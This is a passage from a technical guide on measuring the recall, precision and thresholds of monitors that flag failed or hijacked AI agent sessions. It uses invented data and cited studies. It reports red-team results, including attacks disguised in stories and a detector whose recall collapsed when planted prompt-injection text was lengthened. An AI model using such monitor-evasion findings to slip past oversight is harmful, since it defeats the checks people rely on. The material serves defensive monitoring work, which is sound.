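That is the worst case consistent with the audit at this confidence level. The best guess may be far better, but the audit can't distinguish well between the two. If there were 3 missed failures a week, 2,000 reviews would find none 94% of the time, and if there were 100, they would still find none 13% of the time.

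Showing that recall is at least 50% would require an upper bound of 7 missed failures a week, which would take about 43,000 reviews with no failures found. That might not work, because at the true rate of 3 a week, that many reviews would probably find at least one.

Lawyers face the same problem when they search large collections for relevant documents. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the documents a search left behind may contain nothing relevant, which leads to an estimated recall of 100%. People who evaluate their own searches therefore have a reason to keep the sample small. In one of his examples, the search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. With 100 documents sampled from those the search returned and 100 from those it left behind, the average estimate is 31%, and about one sample in twenty would give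 an estimate of 100%.

A standard sample size from another field can also mislead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on sampling 2,399 documents in legal searches, because that sample is large enough to estimate the share of relevant documents left behind to within 2 percentage points. For the invented company, 2 percentage points would be about 2,000 missed failures a week.

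### Review more sessions just below the threshold

Missed failures are likely to be more common just below the threshold than far below it. In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the sessions into groups, called strata, and sample those nearer the threshold at a higher rate. They then weight each failure they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. If they read one session in ten from a stratum, each failure they find there counts as ten.

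The invented company can use its low threshold to split the unflagged sessions in two and review 1,000 from each group.

| Score (invented data) | Sessions a week | Reviewed | Weight of each finding | Failures found | Estimated missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the low and middle thresholds | 1,900 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Below the low threshold | 98,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

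The estimated recall is 7 / (7 + 1.9), or 79%. The upper group actually contains 2 failures a week, and this audit has a 78% chance of finding at least one of them. A simple random sample of 2,000 sessions would include only about 38 from that group, so its chance would be 4%.

The estimate for the low-score group is now even less certain, because it rests on only 1,000 reviews. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the group could be failures, or 294 a week, and recall could be as low as about 2%. A single failure found there would have added 98 to the estimated misses and reduced the estimated recall from 79% to about 7%, so a second person should check any failure found in that group before it enters the calculation.

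Real audits can be just as sensitive. Adeniji and colleagues calculated a recall of 50% from one person's labels on a stratified sample of 30 flagged and 30 unflagged events. The person could judge 24 of the unflagged events, so each represented about 90 others, and the 10 misses among them counted as about 900 in the recall estimate.

The company could split the low-score group further using information other than its monitor's score, such as repeated requests from the user or a high score from a second monitor. It would still need to review a random sample of the rest. If it reviewed 1,000 low-scoring sessions every week for a year without finding a failure, the bound for that group would fall to an average of about 6 missed failures a week over the year.

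Those labels remain useful when the monitor changes, because they describe the sessions. The company can rescore them with the new version if it recorded each session's original chance of selection. But it can't learn from old sessions how new ones will turn out. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) shows that an audit of existing data can't recover missing outcomes from deployment, and tests ways of collecting new evidence instead.

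### Add red-team, synthetic and borrowed failures

Forty failures is a small sample, so the company may want to add red-team or synthetic cases. In red-team cases, people or models deliberately try to cause failures or evade the monitor. Synthetic cases are artificial sessions that imitate failures. If the alarm misses a realistic case of either type, that kind of failure can get past it, but the share it catches depends heavily on which cases the company adds.

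Kramár and colleagues measured how many requests for help with cyberattacks one of their probes missed. They used the same threshold throughout.

| Attack prompts | How the researchers obtained them | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | Applied existing tricks for getting around safeguards to short attack prompts | 2.4% |
| Long prompts | Inserted harmful requests into large amounts of code | 3.0% |
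| Short prompts | Had security experts select and label them | 8.6% |
| Conversations | Generated discussions that start out innocent or ambiguous and escalate | 26.3% |
| Disguised attacks | Had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each attack in a story | 42.5% |

An equal mixture of known jailbreaks and disguised attacks would give a recall of about 78%. A mixture with nine times as many known jailbreaks as disguised attacks would give about 94%, with no change to the probe or threshold. Each figure would match recall in deployment only if real attacks came in the same proportions as the mixture. The company should therefore calculate recall separately for each source.

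Added cases may also be mislabelled. Bista and colleagues dropped a synthetic set of supposed phishing emails after finding that it tested weaknesses in email software. Kramár and colleagues recognised that hiding an attack in a story could make it harmless, so they used another model to check that the responses were harmful.

Synthetic cases can be too easy to detect if they have a recognisable style. A simple text classifier had 97.7% accuracy in identifying the sources of the emails that Bista and colleagues used. If the company's synthetic failures are that distinctive, its monitor may be detecting how they were made. The company can check this by generating harmless sessions in the same way and seeing how many the monitor flags. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged 11.5% of harmless synthetic conversations about security, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, though some of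 that difference probably comes from the security topic.

Synthetic failures can test the reviewers too. If the company hides 50 among the sessions in a random audit and reviewers recognise 40, they are probably overlooking about a fifth of failures like those. If they then found no failures in 2,000 real sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.19% instead of 0.15%.

Incidents at other organisations are real, and usually nobody designed them with the company's monitor in mind. They can include kinds of failure that are missing from the company's own log. But incidents become public only when somebody notices them and chooses to disclose them, so they also have a selective labels problem. The agents involved may have had different tools and permissions than the company's. If the full transcript isn't available, the company has to reconstruct the session before its monitor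 can score it, which makes the example partly synthetic.

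## Adjust for how rare failures are in deployment

Failures are about twenty times rarer in the invented company's weekly traffic (10 in 100,000 sessions) than in its log, so precision will be much lower in deployment than on the log. The company can estimate deployment precision before it switches the alarm on, using the recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate in weekly traffic.

### Calculate precision from the base rate

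Let π be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. The chance that a random session is a failure and raises an alarm is π*R*. The chance that it is harmless and raises an alarm is (1 − π)*F*. Precision is the share of alarms that come from failures:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

At the middle threshold, failures produce 7 alarms a week (70% of 10) and harmless sessions produce about 100 (0.1% of 99,990), so by Bayes' rule precision is 7/107, or 6.5%.

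| Threshold (invented data) | True alarms a week | False alarms a week | Precision in deployment | Precision within the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 2,000 | 0.45% | 8.3% |
| Middle | 7 | 100 | 6.5% | 58% |
| High | 4 | 10 | 28.6% | 89% |

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of failures for each harmless case:

odds of failure after an alarm = odds of failure before it × *R*/*F*.

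The likelihood ratio, *R*/*F*, is how many times more likely a failure is to raise an alarm than a harmless session is. It is 45 at the low threshold, 700 at the middle one and 4,000 at the high one. In deployment, the odds of a failure before an alarm are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the middle threshold's 700 gives 0.07, or 7 real failures for every 100 false alarms. In the log, the odds start at 1 to 500, so multiplying by 700 gives 1.4, which is a precision of 58%.

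For half the alarms to be real, the likelihood ratio has to equal the odds against failure, which are 9,999 to 1 here. With 70% recall, that means a false-positive rate of 0.007%, or 7 false alarms a week. Reducing false alarms raises precision much more than improving recall does. If the middle threshold caught every failure with the same 100 false alarms, precision would rise only from 6.5% to 9%, whereas cutting the false alarms to 10 would raise it to 41%. False alarms also limit precision when failures are more common. The 2018 paper *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* gives the example of a detector with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate. With one positive case for every 100 negatives, half of its alarms are false.

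The calculated precision is only as reliable as the false-positive rate used to calculate it. The high threshold's rate comes from 2 false alarms in 20,000 sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0012% to 0.036%. There could therefore be about 1 to 36 false alarms a week, and precision could be between 10% and 77%. The middle threshold had 20 false alarms in the log, so the range for its precision is narrower, between 4% and 10%.

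### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a site whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about 10 records each, so the base rate is about 1 in 50,000. A detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have 66% precision. With 70% recall, its precision would be 58%.

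At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson counted ten records as one event, so this would mean 100 false alarms and two real ones a day. One security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop taking them seriously. He inferred from studies of operators in power stations and factories that people stop trusting an alarm even when half its warnings are real. He had no such experiments on intrusion detection and acknowledged that his base rate was subjective.

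Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than 1 in 100,000, while a few of the best came close to it.

Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found little progress among detectors that don't rely on signatures of known attacks. Most still had false-positive rates of around 1%, and only rare exceptions got as low as 0.1%. Erbacher applied a rate of 0.37% to a network that received about 120 million packets an hour, which gave roughly 442,700 false alarms an hour. If each analyst checked 12 alarms an hour, every shift would need about 36,900 analysts.

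That staffing figure depends heavily on the unit the detector judges. Erbacher counted packets, and he notes that the problem is less severe when a detector judges whole network sessions. His traffic figure dated from 2011, and many of his examples were papers from around 2017 that he found on the first pages of a search, so this wasn't a full survey. He also found that some papers used "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, while others used it to mean the share of attacks missed. Using either number as *F* in the formula would make the calculated precision meaningless.

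### How detectors for AI agents compare

Recent tests of detectors for AI agents have the same gap between test data and deployment. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven earlier evaluations. Hijacked agents follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, email or other tool output. In test sets containing both attacks and harmless cases, attacks made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

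They then tested several detectors themselves, with thresholds set on training data. One was a logistic regression that used tool names and features of the agent's behaviour. It had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%. Half the runs in the test pool were attacks, so its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was about 80%. If 2% of runs were attacks, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. If 0.1% were attacks, precision would be 0.4%.

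*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports a similar drop for ordinary failures. The 2026 study's detectors had a precision of 97% to 99% on a pool in which 87% of runs had failed. At a 10% false-positive rate, its combined detector caught 63% of failed runs. That implies a precision of 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% do. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision only to 38% and 10%, respectively.

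The drop can surprise even the people who build a detector. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models trained to find malicious commands. When the researchers checked the false positives to adjust the models, they found far more than they had expected, and only later traced this to the base rate.

### Correct predicted probabilities too

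Suppose the company has adjusted its scores so that they work as probabilities on the log. Those probabilities are also too high for deployment. The correction again uses odds:

odds in deployment = odds in the log × (base odds in deployment ÷ base odds in the log).

The base odds of failure are 1 to 9,999 in deployment and 1 to 500 in the log, so the company multiplies every session's odds by about 0.05. A score of 50% means odds of 1, which become 0.05, or a probability of 4.8%. A score of 90% becomes 31%, and 99% becomes 83%.

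The correction keeps the sessions in the same order, so it affects the alarm only when the threshold is meant as a probability of failure. If the company wants an alarm whenever a session is more likely than not to be a failure, it has to set the threshold on the log's scale to about 95%, not 50%.

Errors in the original probabilities carry over to the corrected ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error stays the same size in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If a session scored 50% should have scored 60%, its odds are too low by a factor of 1.5. After the correction it scores 4.8% instead of 7.0%, and its odds are still too low by a factor of 1.5. With 40 failures, the company also has little evidence for telling a 95% score from a 99% one, yet the correction turns these into 49% and 83%.

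### Check that only the base rate has changed

All of these calculations assume that failures and harmless sessions each have the same distribution of scores in deployment as in the log. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses "prior probability shift" for this case, where only the base rate changes, and distinguishes it from other kinds of distribution shift. If the scores of either group are distributed differently in deployment, recall or the false-positive rate changes, and the formula gives the wrong precision even with the right base rate.

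A change in the mix of harmless cases is enough to make the assumption false. The logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs, but 39% of harmless runs designed to look suspicious. If attacks made up 2% of runs, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all designed to look suspicious.

The company can correct for a known change like this by measuring the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless session and weighting each rate by that kind's share of current harmless traffic. Kramár and colleagues measured false-positive rates for their prompted monitor of 0.3% on ordinary coding prompts and 14% on harmless security questions. At those rates, an increase in security questions from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic would raise the overall false-positive rate from 0.44% to 1.7%.

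New tools are harder to correct for, because the log contains no examples of them. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from their detectors to simulate tools that were missing from the training data. With all the names hidden, the false-positive rate of a detector that used the sequence of tool calls rose from 4.5% to 74%. At a 2% attack rate, that would limit its precision to 2.7% even with perfect recall, compared with 24% with no names hidden. The false-positive rate of a version trained with some tool names randomly hidden stayed between 5% and 7%.

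Collecting more information can also raise the false-positive rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that records 1,000 attributes per person and flags anyone who matches at least 15 suspicious ones. If an innocent person has an independent 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, the system flags 0.0226% of innocent people, or about 226 in a city of a million. If it recorded 2,000 attributes and still flagged people at 15 matches, the same calculation would give about 83,000. An AI monitor that counts warning signs would have the same problem if the company added signs without raising the threshold.

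### Estimate the base rate

The invented example simply states its base rate, but a real operator has to estimate it. One tempting method uses the raw alarm rate and needs no reviewers. If *a* is the share of all sessions that raise an alarm, then *a* = π*R* + (1 − π)*F*, and solving for π gives

π = (*a* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 epidemiology paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes its use with language models that grade other models' answers.

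This correction works reasonably well when the event is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, and flagged 26.1% of them. The classifier's recall was 82.5% and its false-positive rate was 5.8%, which gives a corrected share of 26.5%. The false-positive rate came from only 137 harmless skills, but its uncertainty would only move the corrected share between roughly 21% and 29%.

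The method can't give the invented company a usable estimate. At the middle threshold, 0.107% of sessions raise an alarm, and with a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1% the formula gives the correct 10 failures a week. But the company measured that rate from only 20 false alarms, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.061% to 0.154%. The formula gives 66 failures a week at the lower end of that interval and minus 68 at the upper end. The estimate varies this much because failures cause only 7 alarms a week, while the expected number of false alarms could be anywhere from 61 to 154.

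The company would need about 3 million labelled harmless sessions to estimate the expected number of false alarms to within 3.5 a week, which is half the signal. Even then, the weekly alarm count would typically vary by about 10 by chance, so the company would have to average over many weeks.

An early survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the survey's updated estimate of the share of people infected was 1.2%, before weighting for demographics. But the test's false-positive rate could have been anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, and one reanalysis put the share infected between 0% and 2.1%.

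Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the estimator often gives negative results and treats the test's error rates as if they were known exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the estimator's variance grows in proportion to 1/(*R* − *F*)², so the estimate becomes unstable when a monitor can barely tell the two groups apart. The invented monitor avoids that problem because its *R* − *F* is 0.7, but it has another in the numerator, where the company subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

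Pinterest uses the correction selectively. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates each day the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. A language model labels a random sample weighted towards popular and risky items, and the calculation then adjusts for that weighting. If 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller's false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports will be false. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. The invented company's false-positive rate is more than nine-tenths of its alarm rate, so it needs a correction, but this one would mostly add noise.

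### Divide confirmed alarms by recall

A better method is to have reviewers check the alarms and count only the real failures. This removes false alarms from the calculation, provided the reviewers judge the alarms correctly. If they confirm 7 failures in a week at the middle threshold, which catches 70% of failures, the estimate is 7/0.7, or 10 failures.

One week's count is still noisy. Seven confirmed failures are consistent with a true average of about 4 to 21 failures a week. Ten weeks with 70 confirmed failures would narrow that range to about 8 to 13. More weeks wouldn't remove the uncertainty in recall, which the company measured on only 40 failures. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 53% to 83%, so even if the company knew that the alarm caught an average of exactly 7 failures a week, the true average could be anywhere from 8 to 13.

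That interval also doesn't include errors from failures missing from the log. Suppose 20 failures actually happen each week, and half of them are of a kind that the monitor never flags and nobody notices. The true recall is then 35%, but the company would still measure 70% on its log and estimate 10 failures a week.

This error doesn't necessarily affect the company's precision forecasts, because it inflates recall at both thresholds by the same factor and so cancels out. To predict true alarms at the high threshold, the company multiplies its estimated 10 failures a week by that threshold's 40% recall and gets 4. If there are really 20 failures and the true recall is 20%, the answer is still 4. But the company would underestimate missed failures at the high threshold, expecting 6 a week when it would really miss 16.

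*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model used to judge AI agents' conversations in production. The judge caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns, and in one part of the data it flagged nothing. Dividing zero flags by any recall gives an estimate of zero defects, but that is weak evidence that there were none. If the invented company's alarm had a recall of 20% and failures averaged 10 a week, about one week in seven would still pass without a true alarm.

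The study also measured recall over patterns of defects but calculated its alarm rate over single turns of conversation, so it treats its corrected rates as rough illustrations. The invented company would make the same mistake if it measured recall by incident and then divided the number of confirmed sessions by that recall, because one incident can produce dozens of failed sessions.

A company whose scores work as probabilities can also estimate the new base rate without new labels. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, study an algorithm by Saerens and colleagues that starts with a guess at the new base rate, corrects every score for it, and uses the average corrected score as the next guess, repeating until the guess stops changing. The algorithm needs well-calibrated probabilities, which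 modern neural networks usually don't produce without further adjustment. With 10 failures among 100,000 sessions, slightly inflated scores on harmless sessions could easily outweigh the failures in the average.

### Expect the base rate to move

A new model can change the failure rate. *CURA* (2026) compares two computer-using agents on the same 361 tasks. One solved 290 and the other 113, so their failure rates were 20% and 69%. An alarm with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on both agents would have a precision of 63% on the stronger agent and 94% on the weaker one. Upgrading to the stronger agent would therefore make a larger share of alarms false, even though the monitor's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

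The monitor may also catch a different share of failures after a model change, so the company has to measure recall again as well as the base rate. The weaker agent in *CURA* declared failure on 142 tasks, while the stronger one never did. A monitor that flagged such admissions would have caught many of the weaker agent's failures and none of the stronger one's.

New tasks can change the base rate in either direction. If the invented company doubled its harmless traffic by giving agents more routine work, it might still have 10 failures a week. The middle threshold would then raise about 200 false alarms, and precision would fall from 6.5% to 3.4%. Axelsson expected something similar in computer security, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions.

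Attackers can raise the base rate suddenly. A campaign that added 100 failed sessions in one week would raise precision at the middle threshold to about 44% if the monitor caught 70% of them. But attackers have a reason to avoid being caught, so recall might fall too. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attacker's planted text, their logistic regression's recall fell from 77% to 3%, because it had learned to associate attacks with short tool outputs. They didn't test whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agents.

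The alarm can also make failures rarer. People may stop misusing an agent once they know someone is watching, and engineers can fix the faults that alarms reveal. Suppose the invented company eliminates the 4 failures a week that score above the high threshold. The middle threshold catches 3 of the 6 that remain, so its recall falls from 70% to 50% and its precision from 6.5% to about 3%. A manager who saw only those two numbers might conclude that the alarm had stopped working, even though it had helped prevent 4 failures a week.

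### Report precision for a range of base rates

The base rate is uncertain and can change, so the company needs precision figures for several plausible base rates. It can calculate these without collecting more data, as long as it expects recall and the false-positive rate to stay the same.

| Failures per 100,000 sessions (invented data) | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
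| 1 | 0.04% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.45% | 6.5% | 28.6% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 41% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 88% | 98% |

While precision is low, it rises almost in proportion to the base rate. If the company's estimate of the base rate is off by a factor of ten, its estimate of the low threshold's precision at 10 failures per 100,000 sessions will be off by nearly as much. The number of false alarms hardly changes with the base rate, because nearly all sessions are harmless in every row. At the middle threshold, it stays between 99 and 100 per 100,000 sessions, so the company can plan its reviewers' workload more confidently than it can predict how many real failures they will find.

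## Choose between missed failures and false alarms

The hypothetical company can have 9 true alarms a week with 2,000 false ones, 7 with 100, or 4 with 10. The best choice depends on what the company is trying to protect. Operators commonly choose a threshold by capping the false-positive rate, requiring a minimum recall, fixing the number of reviews, maximising an F-score (one number that combines precision and recall), or minimising the expected cost, and these rules lead to different thresholds.

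| Rule (invented data) | Best of the three thresholds |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate of at most 0.5% | Middle |
| Recall of at least 80% | Low |
| At most 40 hours of review a week | Middle |
| Highest F1 score at the deployment base rate | High |
| Least expected cost, if a review costs $50 and a caught failure saves $50,000 | Low |

### Limits on error rates and on reviewers' time

A cap on the false-positive rate suits alarms that block people's work. Applying it requires only harmless sessions, so the company can use the cap before the first failure. But the cap doesn't limit missed failures, so even an alarm that never sounds would meet it.

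A minimum recall suits failures that the company has to catch nearly every time. An alarm that sounded on every session would meet the minimum, so the company also needs a limit on false alarms. Recall is also estimated from recorded failures, which are the scarcest data. The low threshold caught 36 of 40 failures, a recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is 76% to 97%, so the company couldn't be confident of meeting an 80% minimum.

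The number of alarms a team can review depends on its available staff. If each review takes 15 minutes, the low threshold needs about 502 hours of review a week, the middle one 27 and the high one 3.5. One full-time reviewer could handle the middle threshold, while the low one would need about 13 people.

That reviewer has time for 160 sessions a week, so the company could drop the fixed threshold and review the 160 highest-scoring sessions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes quotas like this from independent decisions. Under a quota, a session's chance of review depends on the other sessions. In a week with a lot of legitimate security testing, a failure could go unreviewed even though its score would have put it on the list the week before. The company also can't rank the sessions until the week ends, which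 is too late to block any of them.

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) points out that a cost-based threshold depends only on the costs of the errors, so it can produce more alarms than anyone has time to check. The paper's method adapts the threshold to a limited resource. A simpler compromise is to keep the cost-based threshold and have reviewers open the highest-scoring alarms first.

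### Why the F-score is a poor guide

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

| F1 (invented data) | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the log | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| At the deployment base rate | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The middle threshold has the highest F1 on the log and the high one has the highest F1 in deployment, although each threshold's recall and false-positive rate are the same in both rows. A company that maximised F1 on its log would therefore choose a different threshold from one that maximised it on live traffic, even if both considered missed failures equally serious.

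Choosing a threshold to maximize F1 implies an assumption about those costs. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed that if scores are accurate probabilities, F1 is highest when the alarm sounds for every case whose probability of failure is at least half the best achievable F1. In deployment the invented company can reach an F1 of at least 0.33, so its cut-off would be at least 17%. That cut-off makes sense only if catching a failure is worth no more than the cost of six reviews, or $300 at $50 each.

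The cut-off also depends on the other cases in the batch. In one of the paper's examples, a case with a 10% probability gets flagged if it is the most suspicious in its batch, but not if all the others have a probability of 50%. If a monitor gives every case the same score, flagging everything maximises expected F1. For the invented company, that would mean 100,000 alarms a week.

*Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) finds F1 adequate when the two kinds of error cost about the same, and otherwise proposes a score that includes the ratio of their costs. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, also treats the two errors as equally costly. The invented company would be more accurate if it never raised an alarm than if it used any of its three thresholds, because it would make only 10 errors a week. Yet when Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey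 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

### Compare the cost of a review with the value of a catch

Suppose a review costs *c*, and catching a failure saves *B*. If a session has probability *p* of being a failure, reviewing it gains *pB* on average and costs *c* whatever the reviewer finds. An alarm is worth raising when *pB* > *c*, or

*p* > *c*/*B*.

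With *c* = $50 and *B* = $50,000, the cut-off is 0.1%, or one failure per 1,000 reviews. Only the ratio of *c* to *B* matters, so the company doesn't need exact dollar figures if it can agree on how many reviews one catch is worth. Elkan notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that the costs could also be wasted time or the severity of an illness.

Many papers write the cut-off as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. This is the same rule, because a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs *B* − *c* (the company loses the saving but doesn't pay for the review). Using *B* as the cost of a miss hardly changes the cut-off here, but with a $50 review and a $100 saving it would lower the cut-off from 50% to 33%.

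A worse mistake is to measure costs from different starting points. Elkan found this mistake in a widely used set of loan data, which listed a bank's cost as 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one. The bank has the same cash after either refusal, so the two costs should have been equal. The invented company would make a similar mistake if it counted $50,000 as a gain for each failure it caught and also as a cost for each failure it missed. This would count the same loss twice and halve the cut-off to 0.05%.

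To apply the rule to its three thresholds, the company needs the marginal precision, the share of failures among the alarms that a lower threshold adds. Going from the high threshold to the middle one adds 3 catches and 90 false alarms a week, a marginal precision of 3.2%, well above the 0.1% needed. Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 2 catches and 1,900 false alarms a week, a marginal precision of 0.105%, just above the minimum. The 1,902 extra reviews cost $95,100 a week, and the 2 catches save $100,000.

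The low threshold's overall precision of 0.45% is much higher than its marginal precision because it includes the 7 failures that the middle threshold already catches. The company can use overall precision to judge whether the alarm is worth having at all, but it needs marginal precision to judge whether to lower the threshold further.

| Saving per catch (invented data) | Cut-off | Low: weekly net saving | Middle: weekly net saving | High: weekly net saving |
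|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | −$91,450 | $1,650 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | −$10,450 | $64,650 | $39,300 |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | $349,550 | $344,650 | $199,300 |
| $500,000 | 0.01% | $4,399,550 | $3,494,650 | $1,999,300 |

The case for the low threshold is fragile. If failures were half as common, it would add 1 catch for the same 1,900 false alarms. Marginal precision would fall to 0.053%, and the company would lose about $45,000 a week by choosing the low threshold over the middle one. It would also lose money if reviewers overlooked the failure in a fifth of the failed sessions they opened, because the average saving per failed session opened would fall to $40,000 and the cut-off would rise to 0.125%. Catching a second failed session from the same incident may also save much less than catching the first.

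Sampling error alone could reverse the result. The 2 extra catches a week come from 8 of the 40 logged failures, and the 95% confidence interval for that share is 9% to 36%, so the extra catches could be worth about $45,000 to $180,000 a week, compared with a review cost of about $95,000. Because net savings are this close at $50,000 a catch, the company could reasonably choose the middle threshold and avoid hiring a dozen reviewers.

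The best threshold probably lies between the low and middle ones. The 0.105% failure rate is an average over the roughly 1,900 sessions that score in that range, and those near the top are more likely to be failures than those near the bottom. It may therefore be worth reviewing only the higher-scoring sessions in the range.

### Turn scores into probabilities

The company can calculate marginal precision by counting, without treating any score as a probability. But it has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the base rate change, and 8 failures are too few to divide into finer groups. Probability calibration avoids the repeated search, because an operator who has calibrated the scores once can calculate the right cut-off for any costs with simple arithmetic (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021, *Classifier Calibration*).

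The rule fails if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. A monitor might score sessions at 0.02 when only one in 10,000 fails. Because 0.02 is above the 0.1% threshold, the rule would trigger reviews that aren't worthwhile. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same warning about using fixed cost thresholds with overconfident models.

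The three standard methods each fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities, using labelled cases that the monitor wasn't trained on.

**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve,

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*ws* + *b*))),

where *s* is the score, and *w* and *b* are the values that make the observed labels most likely. It has only two numbers to estimate, so it can work with few failures. The S shape is exactly right if the scores of failures and of harmless cases both follow bell curves of equal width. When Silva Filho and colleagues tried it on a model whose probabilities were already too extreme, it did little to help, because this curve pushes probabilities away from the middle. For scores that are already probabilities, they recommend converting them to log-odds first.

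**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability of failure never falls as the score rises. It groups sessions with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm described earlier, so it can fit any rising shape, but it gives every session in a group the same probability. It can also give the lowest group a probability of exactly 0, and then no alarm would be justified there, however large the saving from catching a failure. People often replace the zeros with a small number, but when the cut-off is 0.1%, that number can determine whether thousands of sessions raise alarms.

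**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds of every probability by one number, *T*. A *T* above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. At *T* = 2, for example, 99.9% becomes 96.9% and 0.1% becomes 3.1%. A probability of 50% stays at 50% whatever the value of *T*, so the method can't correct a monitor that overstates the risk of every session.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, applied temperature scaling to a small language model that predicts whether an AI agent will fail its task. They fitted a separate temperature for each of three agents and measured the average gap between predicted and observed failure rates. The gap fell from 0.245 to 0.136 for one agent and from 0.355 to 0.150 for another, but hardly changed for the third, from 0.133 to 0.129. The remaining errors of about 13 to 15 percentage points may be tolerable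 for their cut-off of 60%, but predictions this inaccurate would be useless for a cut-off of 0.1%.

For the invented company, with 40 failures, Platt scaling is probably the best of the three methods. Failures are rarer in deployment than in the log, so the 0.1% cut-off would correspond to about 2% on the log's scale.

Even good calibration guarantees only that estimated probabilities are right on average. According to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), cases with the same estimated probability can have very different true probabilities. Suppose that half of the 1,900 sessions between the low and middle thresholds involve access to a live database, and that both extra failures are in that half. Reviewing only those sessions would catch the same failures with half as many reviews.

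### The weights that Google DeepMind used for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the thresholds of their cyberattack probes with weights instead of prices. They minimised a weighted average of three error rates: false positives on ordinary harmless traffic (weight 50), missed attacks (weight 5), and false positives on harmless security requests that resemble attacks (weight 2). They chose these weights because attacks are very rare (their text says "true negatives", apparently by mistake) and because they almost never want to flag ordinary requests but accept occasionally flagging harmless ones that resemble attacks.

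According to the paper's list of datasets, the data for choosing thresholds contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore affected the comparison of finished monitors, including those that combine a probe with a language model, but not the choice of thresholds.

They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then changed it after seeing how many attacks got through. The table shows the results for the probe design they selected.

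| Error on test prompts | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that escalate over a conversation missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
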